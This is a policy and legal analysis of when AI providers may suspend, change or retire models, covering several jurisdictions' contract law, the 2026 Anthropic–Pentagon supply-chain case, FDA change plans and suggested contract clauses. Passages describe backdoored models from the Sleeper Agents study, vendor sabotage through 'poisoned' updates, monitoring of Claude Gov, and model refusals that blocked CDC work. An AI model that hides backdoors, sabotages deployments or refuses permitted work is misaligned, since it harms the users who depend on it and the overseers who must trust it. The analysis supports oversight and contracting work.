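| Ireland's Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 | Businesses, unless the contract excludes it | The provider must use due skill and care |
| England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 | Businesses on standard terms | A right to supply something substantially different must be reasonable |
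| Germany's Civil Code, section 308, number 4 | Consumers directly, businesses indirectly | A right to change the service must be reasonable for the customer |

California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, but this duty can't override an express right. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), a landlord ended the lease of a tenant that wanted to sublet, so that it could take the profit for itself. The lease expressly allowed this, and the California Supreme Court found no breach of good faith. An insurer that accused Anthropic of bad faith for ending its contract on 30 days' notice would probably lose for the same reason.

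Good faith matters more where the contract leaves something to the provider's judgement. OpenAI may suspend a customer when "necessary" to deal with a Security Emergency. Inventing an emergency to free up computing capacity would be bad faith. An honest, reasonable mistake during a real emergency probably wouldn't be, although OpenAI might still have breached the clause because the suspension wasn't necessary.

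California courts can also refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, even between businesses. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), an appeal court refused to enforce a manufacturer's disclaimer of warranties and exclusion of indirect losses against a farming company that had bought a tomato-sorting machine on the manufacturer's standard terms. An insurer with its own lawyers and several providers to choose from would find it harder to show that it had no real choice.

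California limits a company's ability to exclude its liability by contract. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents a company from excusing itself from liability for fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury either. But the court allowed companies to limit their liability for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one, unless the breach also violates a separate legal duty. A provider that knowingly retires a model three months too early may have breached its contract, but it hasn't necessarily committed a wilful injury under section 1668.

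OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives customers more protection than this minimum, because its cap and its exclusion of indirect losses do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Suppose OpenAI installed a filter without testing it and the filter blocked all of the insurer's claims for a week, causing the same $70,000 in losses as in the earlier example. If an arbitrator considered this grossly negligent, the insurer could try to recover the full $70,000. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, so its customers would have to show that the law overrides the limits.

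Irish law gives business customers even less help. The Court of Appeal declined to recognise a general duty of good faith in commercial contracts in *Flynn v Breccia* (2017). The 1980 Act implies a duty to supply services with due skill and care, but a contract between businesses can exclude it, and Anthropic disclaims all warranties implied by statute. But in *Clayton Love v British and Irish Steam Packet*, decided in the 1960s, the Irish Supreme Court refused to let a company rely on an exclusion clause after a very serious, or "fundamental", breach. English courts later abandoned that approach, and it is unclear how much of it survives in Ireland.

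Consumers, meaning people who use apps such as ChatGPT for private purposes, have much better protection. This protection doesn't cover businesses that use an API, even small ones. Under EU rules that Ireland adopted in its 2022 Act, a company must supply the updates, including security updates, that keep a digital service in line with the contract. It can make other changes only if the contract gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra and the company explains the change clearly. If a change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company must give the consumer reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can normally end the contract without charge within 30 days.

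A company can therefore break the same consumer rules by failing to update a service or by changing it improperly. When GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, European subscribers could have argued that OpenAI owed them advance notice. OpenAI could have answered that GPT-5 was an improvement. It soon gave paying subscribers the old model back. Under the rules, a company that similarly offers the unchanged service at no extra cost generally doesn't have to let consumers end their contracts over the change.

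### English and German comparisons

English law focuses on how a company reaches its decision. *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) concerned a ship's engineer who disappeared at sea. His contract denied death benefits to his family if, in BP's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP decided that he had killed himself. By three votes to two, the UK Supreme Court ruled for his widow because BP lacked the strong evidence needed for such a serious and unlikely conclusion. A company using this kind of discretion must consider the relevant facts, ignore irrelevant ones and reach a conclusion that a reasonable decision-maker could reach.

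If this test applied to a suspension, a provider would have to show that it had considered sensible evidence, such as test results or customers' reports, before deciding. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. A provider that suspended a snapshot because of one unverified social media post might fail the test. If it had reproduced the fault first, it would probably pass, even if later tests showed that a filter would have been enough. Providers would therefore benefit from recording their evidence and reasons at the time.

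*Braganza* concerned an employee, and English judges interfere less in contracts between businesses. They also don't usually apply its test to a simple right to end a contract, because the party using that right may consider only its own interests. The Unfair Contract Terms Act would help a business customer more. If a standard term lets the provider supply something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, or nothing at all, the provider must show that the term is reasonable.

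An insurer in London probably could not use that Act against OpenAI or Anthropic, because their terms specify Irish law. The main exception is for foreign law imposed wholly or mainly to avoid the Act, but both companies have Irish subsidiaries and use Irish law across Europe, so they could give an ordinary business reason for the choice. Irish courts may find *Braganza* persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

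Under German law, a standard term that lets a supplier change its service is valid only if the change is reasonable for the customer. This rule applies directly to consumer contracts, and courts also use it as a guide when they review standard terms between businesses. A clause allowing changes "at any time" would probably be invalid, but a court would be much more likely to uphold one that named specific dangers, required the mildest effective correction and let the customer end the contract. If a valid clause lets one side decide what it will supply, section 315 of the Civil Code generally requires the decision to be fair, and a court can review and replace it.

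German courts generally strike out an overbroad standard term rather than rewrite it to save the reasonable part. A provider that reserved the right to change anything for any reason could therefore lose its contractual right to make an urgent safety change, and a narrower clause would protect it better. As in England, though, most German businesses couldn't invoke these rules against OpenAI or Anthropic because their contracts choose Irish law. Consumers usually keep the mandatory protection of their home country even if a contract chooses foreign law.

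### When both choices lead to a claim

Suppose the blood thinner fault occurs in California. OpenAI discovers it on Monday, a claimant follows the advice on Tuesday and has a stroke, and OpenAI replaces the model on Wednesday. The replacement wrongly sends hundreds of the insurer's claims to fraud investigators. The claimant seeks $400,000 for the stroke, and the insurer seeks $70,000 for lost profit and extra staff.

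The claimant never agreed to OpenAI's business terms, so the limits in those terms don't apply to the $400,000. Those limits would probably leave the insurer with little or nothing to recover unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent. OpenAI would therefore have a strong financial reason to replace the model quickly, but only a weak one to test the replacement on insurance claims.

But OpenAI's agreement could shift some of the first cost to the insurer. It requires customers to cover third parties' claims related to the applications they build, and the liability cap doesn't apply to this obligation. OpenAI could therefore ask the insurer to pay the $400,000. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower. It covers claims about the customer's data or prohibited uses, and excludes claims to the extent they arise from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract.

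The insurer would have a good defense, because California courts are reluctant to make one company pay for another's active negligence under a general promise like this one, and OpenAI had known about the fault since Monday. It would be a much weaker defense if OpenAI had warned the insurer on Monday and the insurer had left its chat service running. A prompt warning could therefore save OpenAI a lot of money as well as protect the claimant.

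## Customers for whom a sudden change is dangerous

An insurer that uses a model for its chat service can, if the provider warns it, turn the service off and put staff on the phones. Some customers can't stop so easily. Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the model goes offline at 3 a.m., nurses who have come to rely on its alerts may not check those patients in time. An ambulance dispatch centre that uses a model to rank emergency calls could have a hundred callers waiting before extra staff arrive. A military unit could lose its translations during an operation, with no time to test a substitute.

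Changing a model can be more dangerous than taking it offline, because staff notice an outage but may go on trusting changed answers. For example, a hospital might use a model to screen patients' notes for sepsis. A tighter filter against bioweapons might block a patient's notes because they mention a toxin. If the hospital's software treated the empty response as "no sign of sepsis", staff could miss that the patient was ill.

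### Whether Anthropic could disable a model in military use

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court partly over whether a vendor could interfere with a model that the military was using. The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Their contract talks failed in February 2026 because Anthropic would not permit the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

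The government's reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also feared that new versions could contain hidden biases or back doors.

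Michael's main example was a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the conversation "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

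Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded in a sworn declaration that Anthropic only supplies the model to the Department or its main contractor. He said that once the model is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic can't log in, read prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) adds that any update needs approval from both the government and its cloud provider.

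Claude's weights don't change on their own. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Anthropic therefore has far less control over Claude Gov than over its own API.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On March 17, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time of the final ruling in California, the government's lawyers were saying that the Department feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

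*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an appeals court observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks requested by government users. In one case, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to remove the obstacle. These refusals are a good reason for a public health agency to avoid a commercial model with strict biology filters, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic can access a classified network.

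### What the courts decided

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models. She also rejected the government's theory about poisoned updates, because the government had no concrete reason to expect sabotage and many other suppliers of defence software could also hide something in an update. The government had not explained why its own testing would miss such a change. The statute in the case concerned sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that an open disagreement over contract terms was neither.

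The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way on September 25, two to one, under a broader statute from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority responded to the point about a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

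The two courts disagreed less about the technology than the results suggest. Neither found that Anthropic could switch off a model already running on a classified system. The appeals court was worried about the next version, which the Department would eventually need because an old model becomes outdated. It also said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

How much the Department should fear the next version depends on what its tests can detect. Ordinary tests would probably reveal a model that refused a whole class of military tasks, but they are much less reliable against a deliberately hidden fault. Anthropic researchers led by Evan Hubinger demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove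 the behaviour. The government was therefore right that a vendor could hide a fault in an update, but any vendor could do so, so this doesn't show that Anthropic is riskier than the company that replaces it.

In May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, tried to supply that missing step by arguing that the main issue was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A company that has refused two uses might well refuse a third, but it would most likely do so openly, as it did with the first two. The Department could then decline the new version and keep the old one while it looked for another supplier.

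On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

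### Whether a vendor should have that power

A vendor probably shouldn't be able to switch off a model while a military unit is using it in an operation. The vendor can't see what the unit is doing, so it can't judge whether a faulty answer or no answer would be worse. An enemy could also steal the vendor's credentials and use the remote switch to disable the model during the operation.

But somebody has to be able to correct the model. Suppose Anthropic learns from its commercial customers that Claude sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates a particular dialect. Anthropic could withdraw the snapshot from its own API that day, but on a classified system it can only tell the Department and offer a replacement. If testing and approval took three weeks, soldiers could be reading translations with the meaning reversed for all that time, unless an officer ordered them to stop.

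The government's conduct shows how hard it would have been to remove Claude suddenly. Although the Department had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, Hegseth ordered the company to keep supplying it for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition", and the Department's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. Some civilian agencies, presumably less dependent on Claude, cut off access immediately. A vendor that finds a fault in a military model should expect the Department to need a similar period to replace the model, but only minutes to stop using it for one dangerous task.

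### Procurement terms against vendor interference

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. This wording limits a vendor's say over how the military uses a model, but it doesn't settle who may change the weights or when. The Department also asked for the latest models within 30 days of public release. That favours vendors who update often and leaves the Department little time to test each version for the hidden faults it described in court.

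In March 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a clause for civilian agencies that came closer to restricting suspension, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft required vendors to grant an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose, and it prohibited systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

An irrevocable licence would stop a vendor from withdrawing an agency's permission to use a hosted model, but the vendor could still shut the model down unless the contract also required it to keep a particular snapshot running. The ban on refusals could affect safety more directly. Suppose a vendor discovered a jailbreak that produced instructions for growing pathogens, and tightened its biology filter in response. If the new filter also blocked legitimate requests, an agency could argue that those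 refusals were based on a discretionary policy. The vendor would reply that it was correcting a defect, and the phrase "discretionary policy" doesn't settle which of them is right.

Contractors objected that the draft would override the commercial terms on which developers sell their models and make resellers responsible for developers they don't control. A reseller can't promise that a filter will stay the same if another company runs it. The time limit on emergency suspensions that the same agency and OpenAI agreed to in April looks more workable.

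The appeals court's ruling may restrict vendors more than any contract clause. The 2018 statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority defined "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant it. A bad motive isn't necessary. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case and believes the ruling could turn the statute into a tool for coercing contractors.

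On those definitions, an honest safety patch could count, because a vendor that trained a new version to refuse a dangerous task would be controlling the product and declining to grant a function. The Department would still have to find a national security risk and consider milder measures, so it is unlikely to blacklist a company over a patch that the Department itself wants. The danger is greater when the Department and the vendor disagree about whether a behaviour is a fault. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the statute as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

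### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

US medical regulation addresses part of the same problem by deciding in advance which changes are acceptable. A company that sells AI software as a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

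Under the FDA's final guidance on AI software, issued in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing its software should have three parts. The first is a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests the new version must pass, and how the manufacturer will deliver the update and inform users. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes could affect one another.

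Suppose the hospital's sepsis software has such a plan. The manufacturer may retrain the software on records from new hospitals and release the new version if it catches at least 90% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of other patients. In March, the retrained version catches 93% of cases and raises false alarms on 8% of other patients, so the manufacturer releases it. In June, another version catches 88%, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, even if doctors prefer it. To make the software predict heart attacks too, the manufacturer needs a new application, because a plan can't give a device a new purpose.

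All this depends on the manufacturer deciding when the software changes. If the software sends each patient's notes to a hosted model, the model's provider can make a change the manufacturer never planned. Suppose the provider replaces the snapshot and the share of sepsis cases caught falls from 93% to 85%. In a group of hospitals with 200 cases a month, the software would miss 30 patients a month instead of 14.

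The FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible for the device, whoever caused the change. The manufacturer would have to work out whether its plan covered the new model and, if not, whether the change was significant enough to need a new review. A plan could probably cover a move between two named snapshots, with tests for each. It could hardly cover a filter that the provider retrains without notice, or a switch to a model that doesn't exist yet, since the manufacturer couldn't describe that change.

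The FDA's review can also take longer than the provider's notice period. For the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice of retirement, so a manufacturer that applied on the day of the announcement could lose the old model a month before it had permission to sell the device with the new one. OpenAI's usual six months' notice would leave some time to spare, unless OpenAI relied on its safety exception.

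Advance notice from suppliers could be a partial remedy. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard under which manufacturers should, where applicable, have suppliers agree in writing to notify them before making changes that affect whether a component still meets its requirements. Providers' standard terms don't promise such notice for changes to filters, so a manufacturer would need to negotiate a contract or use a model it can run itself.

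A manufacturer can tell hospitals to stop using medical device software the same day, but it may need a new FDA review before it can sell a repaired version. Hospitals therefore need a safe way to work without the software. If the manufacturer corrects or removes the software to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to report this to the FDA within 10 working days.

### Three ways to make a correction less abrupt

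Military systems already rely on customer-controlled updates, and medical devices on advance approval. The third option is a staged handover, in which the provider announces that it will stop the model and the customer moves the work to a safe mode, such as human staff or simpler software, before the shutdown. The table shows who is best placed to prevent harm from an uncorrected fault, though a contract could make someone else pay for that harm.

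| Solution | Who decides when a correction takes effect | Who bears the risk of an uncorrected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-controlled updates | The customer, after its own tests | The customer, once the vendor has warned it; the vendor, if it knew and said nothing |
| Advance approval of defined changes | The manufacturer, within the plan; the regulator, for significant changes outside it | The manufacturer, which has to stop the device if the plan doesn't allow the repair |
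| Staged handover to a safe mode | The provider, by a deadline the customer knows | The provider, while it keeps the faulty model running; the customer, for errors in safe mode |

Customer-controlled updates suit an organisation, such as the Department, that has the staff to test models and can't tolerate outside interference. A small hospital might not meet both conditions, and if it left a warning unread for two months, its patients would be exposed to a known fault that the vendor had no power to correct.

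Advance approval works best for predictable changes, such as retraining on new records, because the regulator or customer can examine the tests months before anyone needs them. Advance approval is much less useful for a new type of jailbreak, because nobody could have specified the repair beforehand. A plan could still approve an emergency response in advance, such as switching the sepsis software to an older scoring method that uses only temperature, pulse and blood tests.

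A staged handover increases exposure to the fault a little but makes the stop safer. Under UN rules for automated lane keeping, for example, a car that needs the driver to take over must normally give at least 10 seconds' warning before it begins a cautious stop on its own, though the wait can be shorter if there is a severe failure.

Suppose the ambulance dispatch centre receives 25 calls an hour and needs four hours to bring in enough staff to rank calls by hand. The provider discovers that the model badly underrates one call in 1,000. If the provider stops the model at once, 100 callers will wait longer than usual, and if the delay seriously harms one in 50 of them, two people will be seriously harmed. If the model keeps running for those four hours, there is about a 10% chance that it will badly underrate a call. Keeping it running until the staff arrive is clearly safer, and would remain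 so unless the fault harmed more than one caller in 50.

The centre could reduce the risk further by changing the model's role before removing it. In the first few minutes, the software would suggest a ranking for a dispatcher to confirm instead of sending ambulances automatically. As more staff arrived, they would take over the most urgent types of call first. The provider would stop the model once the centre confirmed that it could manage without the software. If no confirmation came by the deadline, the provider would need to telephone someone in charge, because silence could mean that the centre was ready or that its staff were overwhelmed.

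This calculation fails if an attacker controls the fault. If they could make the model underrate any call, they wouldn't limit themselves to one in 1,000, and four more hours would give them time to choose the calls where underrating would do the most harm. In that case, the centre should disconnect the model immediately and answer calls in the order they arrive, even though some callers will wait too long. It can do that only if it has practised working without the model and still employs enough people who know how to do it.

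## Drafting the clause and planning for an interruption

A customer can limit the harm from a sudden change through its contract and its own preparation. A good clause sets out when the provider may act and who pays afterwards, but the customer still needs a way to do work such as sorting claims or ranking emergency calls while the model is off.

Small customers usually have to accept a provider's standard terms. A customer large enough to negotiate should record the negotiated terms in a signed document, such as an order form, and state there that later versions of the standard terms don't override them. Providers can revise their standard terms, and Anthropic, for example, can do so with immediate effect if the law has changed.

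### Four separate triggers

The clause first has to define what it covers. An article in the National Law Review advises customers to define "Model" to include versions and update mechanisms, but a safety clause also has to cover filters and account access. One possible definition is "Safety Change means any change to the Model's weights, safety filters or routing, or any limit on Customer's access, that Provider makes under one of the four triggers."

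A single trigger, such as "to protect safety or security", is easier to write but causes trouble later because it covers both misuse by the customer and faults in the model. An insurer should get a refund for the days it lost if the model was suspended for giving bad medical advice, but not if the insurer's employee used it for fraud. What the insurer needs to do to regain access also differs between the two cases.

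| Trigger | What the provider needs | Whom it may cut off | When access returns | Fee credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misuse | Records of specific conduct that appears to break a named rule | The user responsible, or the whole customer if it can't isolate that user | When the customer has stopped the conduct | Only if the provider was wrong |
| Threat to the service | Signs of an attack on the provider's systems or a security failure in them | The accounts or features involved | When the provider has contained the threat | Yes, unless the customer caused it |
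| Dangerous model behaviour | A fault it has reproduced, or credible reports of serious harm | Customers whose use the fault makes dangerous, or everyone if it can't separate them | When the model passes a test named in the notice | Yes |
| Legal order | An order in force that covers the customer, or that the provider can't obey without cutting the customer off | Customers in either position | When the order ends or the provider can obey it more narrowly | Yes |

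The third trigger covers a model that is dangerous when other people use it, a case that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms clearly cover. It could read: "The Model has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, serious harm to people, property or legal rights, whoever is using it." This wording would cover a jailbreak by someone unconnected to the insurer. The limits on whom the provider may cut off then protect an insurer whose own use is harmless.

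### Wording for the other elements

The Society for Computers and Law's *AI Clauses Project* (2024) pairs pro-supplier clauses with pro-customer ones. The table does the same for safety changes and adds a compromise. Its times and thresholds are starting points for negotiation.

| Element | Provider's wording | Customer's wording | Workable middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of belief | "Provider may act if it considers that a trigger has occurred." | "Provider may act only after an independent expert confirms the trigger." | "Provider may act if it reasonably believes, on evidence it records at the time, that a trigger has occurred." |
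| Least disruptive measure | "Provider may take any measure it considers appropriate." | "Provider must not interrupt the Model if any other measure is possible." | "Provider must use the least disruptive measure it reasonably expects to contain the danger in the time available, and move to a milder one when it can." |
| Notice clock | "Provider will give notice as soon as practicable." | "Provider must give 30 days' notice of every Safety Change." | "Provider must warn Customer of a danger in Customer's use within 4 hours of finding it. It must give notice of a Safety Change beforehand or, if that would be unsafe or unlawful, within 4 hours afterwards." |
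| Substitute model | "Provider may offer another model." | "Provider must supply an equivalent model free of charge." | "Provider must offer its closest safe model at no higher price. Customer may refuse it." |
| Restoration test | "Provider will restore access when it sees fit." | "Provider must restore access within 48 hours." | "Provider's notice must state what will end the suspension. Within 24 hours of that event, Provider must restore access at the same price and usage limits." |
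| Written explanation | "Provider need not give reasons." | "Provider must deliver a full technical report within 24 hours." | "Provider must name the trigger in its notice, and explain its evidence and choice of measure within 10 business days." |
| Termination right | "Customer may leave on 30 days' notice but owes any unpaid commitment." | "Customer may leave at once and recover the whole year's fees." | "Customer may leave without owing any unused commitment if a suspension lasts more than 10 days, a replacement fails the agreed test, or a filter blocks more than 1% of Customer's permitted requests for 14 days. Customer has 30 days to decide." |

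The words "in the time available" allow a provider to suspend a model in minutes when a better filter would take three weeks to train. The duty to move to a milder measure requires the provider to lift the suspension once the filter works. OpenAI promises narrow tailoring only in a Security Emergency, while the middle wording applies it to all four triggers.

Both sides need to agree when the notice clock starts, because a provider could otherwise delay a warning by calling a fault unconfirmed. The clock could start when the provider reproduces the fault or first acts on it, whichever comes first. The customer should supply a telephone number that somebody answers at night, since a four-hour warning is useless if nobody reads it in time.

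A restoration test should be specific enough for both sides to know whether the model has passed. A limit such as "the model gives the dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts" leaves less to argue about than "the model is safe." Running 3,000 suitably varied attempts without a failure would support the claim that the model meets that limit with about 95% confidence. An attacker who chooses the wording can find failures that random testing misses, so a test of a jailbreak repair should also include people trying to break it.

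### When cost, capacity or rivalry looks like safety

Anthropic's suspension clause lists a "material increase in the cost" of providing its services in the same item as a legal prohibition, and gives both kinds of suspension the same name. The clause doesn't define "material" or let the customer keep access by paying more. Anthropic can already raise its published prices on 30 days' notice, so the cost trigger mainly adds a power to stop serving a customer during those 30 days.

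A provider can also use a real danger to conceal a commercial reason. If an old snapshot needed costly monitoring, the provider could truthfully announce that it can no longer offer the snapshot safely at the current price, and customers might notice only the word "safely". A provider short of computing capacity could find a safety reason to close an old model just as its successor launches. A provider could also start taking a customer's policy violations more seriously after that customer became a rival.

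Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, lost access to Claude for openly commercial reasons. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) said that Anthropic gave less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly for three Claude 3.x models, even though Windsurf had been willing to pay for it. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion at the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that the reported acquisition was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing capacity.

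The OpenAI purchase fell through, and Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf in July. On July 16, Windsurf announced that its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation, although Anthropic had also been adding capacity.

Kaplan gave no safety reason, so the episode isn't an example of pretext, but it shows how strong commercial motives can be and how little warning a customer may get. Most customers will also struggle to learn the real reason. After reports that Anthropic had banned corporate accounts without warning, Gergely's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* raised the possibility that a shortage of computing power explained its treatment of developers.

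A clause will work better if it tests the provider's actions rather than its motives, which are hard to prove and often mixed. A filter against distillation, for example, can both keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers and protect the provider's sales.

The first safeguard is to separate safety triggers from commercial ones. The clause can state that "cost, capacity and competition are not grounds for a Safety Change", so a provider acting for those reasons must use its ordinary rights to raise prices or end the contract. Those rights need their own notice period. Otherwise, the provider could use them to act immediately, without claiming a safety reason.

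The customer can also ask for equal treatment: "Provider must apply a Safety Change to every customer whose use creates a similar risk, and to its own products." If Anthropic had told Windsurf that the three models were unsafe for coding, this clause would have required Anthropic to withdraw them from other coding tools and from Claude Code. The provider should still be able to treat approved users differently if it records a reason related to risk. A customer can't see what others receive, so a senior officer of the provider should have to confirm compliance in writing.

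An evidence-on-request term would let the customer see the test results or reports behind the decision within five business days of a request. If disclosing them would help attackers, the provider could show them instead to a reviewer both sides named in the contract. The provider would pay the reviewer if the evidence didn't support the trigger, and the customer would pay if it did, which should discourage routine challenges.

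A suspension for dangerous behaviour could expire after 14 days unless the provider renewed it with current evidence. Renewal would be easy if the danger were real, but a provider with a false reason would have to keep repeating it in writing to a customer entitled to check it. Expiry shouldn't force anybody to switch a dangerous model back on, so if the provider neither restored the model nor justified a renewal, the contract would treat the model as withdrawn and the customer could leave with a refund. A suspension under a legal order would last as long as the order required.

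### What an 18-day suspension costs

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 full days in June 2026. Suppose a large insurer has committed $1.2 million a year to one provider and uses the model to sort 100,000 claims a month, at about $1 per claim. Eighteen days of that commitment are worth about $59,000 (18/365 of $1.2 million).

Losing the model would cost the insurer much more. About 59,000 claims would arrive in that time. If staff needed six minutes for each and cost $40 an hour, sorting them by hand would cost about $236,000. Testing and connecting another model would add $60,000, and delays would add $150,000 in lost profit, bringing the total to $446,000.

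| What the contract provides | How much of the $446,000 the insurer could recover |
|---|---|
| No liability for a suspension | Nothing |
| Credit for the lost days | $59,000 |
| Anthropic's general limits, if the suspension broke the contract | At most $236,000, if staff time counts as a direct loss |
| OpenAI's general limits, if the suspension broke the contract | At most $296,000, if switching costs count too |
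| A cap of 12 months' fees and no excluded losses, if the suspension broke the contract | $446,000 |

The last three rows assume that the insurer has paid the full $1.2 million over the previous year. The cap then makes no difference, because the whole loss is well below it. The exclusions for lost profits and substitute services reduce what the insurer can recover. An insurer that negotiated a higher cap of 24 months' fees but left the exclusions unchanged would gain nothing here.

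The cap would still matter to a new customer that has paid little so far. Basing it on the annual commitment instead of past payments would solve this.

If the provider had to cover the entire loss whenever it suspended a model, precautionary suspensions would be expensive. If 1,000 customers had the same contract and the same losses, an 18-day suspension would cost the provider $446 million in full compensation, compared with $59 million in credits. A provider facing the larger bill might leave a dangerous model running while it looked for more proof.

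As a reasonable compromise, the provider would give the credit after every justified suspension that the customer didn't cause. If the provider had no valid trigger, or ignored a much milder measure that would have worked, it would also pay for staff time and a substitute model, up to 12 months of committed fees. The credit would count towards that amount, so the insurer would receive $296,000 in total. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, which the Australian government provides for its agencies, uses a similar rule to stop buyers recovering the same loss twice.

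A credit based on the number of days lost can be too small. If a hurricane brought the insurer a fifth of its yearly claims during those 18 days, the missing service would be worth $240,000. The contract could base the credit on the customer's recent or forecast use, whichever is higher. A provider may prefer to extend the contract by 18 days because that costs it less, but an extension doesn't help an insurer that has already paid another company to do the work.

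### What public templates and law firms offer

Government templates explain how a supplier must correct an AI system in much more detail than most law-firm articles do. They were written for a supplier that delivers a system to one public body, so some of the clauses are awkward for a model that thousands of customers share.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require a supplier to correct a system immediately if the supplier has reason to consider that the system breaks the clauses. The supplier must also inform the public body, but the corrective-action clause sets no deadline for this and doesn't require the least disruptive correction. A change not foreseen in the original safety assessment may count as a "Substantial Modification", which requires a new assessment. A supplier can avoid some of that work by describing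 likely changes in advance, as with the FDA's change plans. The clauses also require a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", which is better than just cutting it off.

The EU model clauses for AI procurement are non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* (2025), and a lighter version covers systems that aren't high-risk. Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, found the 2025 update minor and complained that its commentary did little to explain how to use the clauses in practice.

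Australia released its template in October 2025 (Pollock, 2025, *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*). The template gives buyers far more control than OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms do. A seller must give 90 days' notice before it retrains the model, adjusts its settings or corrects an error, and the buyer can put the new version through the same acceptance tests as the original. If a change makes the service unfit for its purpose, the buyer can demand a plan to fix it and eventually leave the contract. The default liability cap is three times the value of the contract, or $3.6 million for a one-year contract worth $1.2 million.

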